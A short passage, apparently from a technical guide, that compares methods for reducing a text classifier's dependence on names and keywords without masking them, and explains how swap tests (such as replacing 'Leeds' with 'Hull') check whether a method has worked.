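| Method | How it chooses tokens | Recogniser needed? | What the tests covered | Compared with masking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESEMBLE | All names of a chosen type, plus a short list of standard names | Yes, for every new text | Organisations and people | No |
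| CoBA | Five classifiers | No | Automatically chosen words and gendered words | For gendered words only |
| Zhu and colleagues | All names found | Yes, in training | People, places and organisations together | No |
| Mensah and colleagues | The marked items | Yes, unless the data already mark them | People, organisations, places, dates and amounts | Yes |
| Chew and colleagues | None, because the limits apply to the whole model | No | Planted ordinary words | No |
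| Moon and colleagues | Frequency or attention | No | Automatically chosen keywords | With keywords hidden in training |

Methods that don't use a recogniser avoid its uneven errors, which matters for a classifier that has to read messages from many regions. A penalty on weights is probably the easiest to try, since it adds one term to the loss and no work at prediction time. RESEMBLE suits a classifier that the engineer cannot retrain.

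All of these methods leave the names in the text, so the swap test still works. An engineer can swap "Leeds" for "Hull" and compare the flip rates before and after applying the method. A masked classifier does not allow this comparison. She should also run swaps that ought to change the label, such as a different town in the message to the control room or a different score in a one-line review. If those predictions stop changing too, the method has suppressed evidence that the classifier needed.
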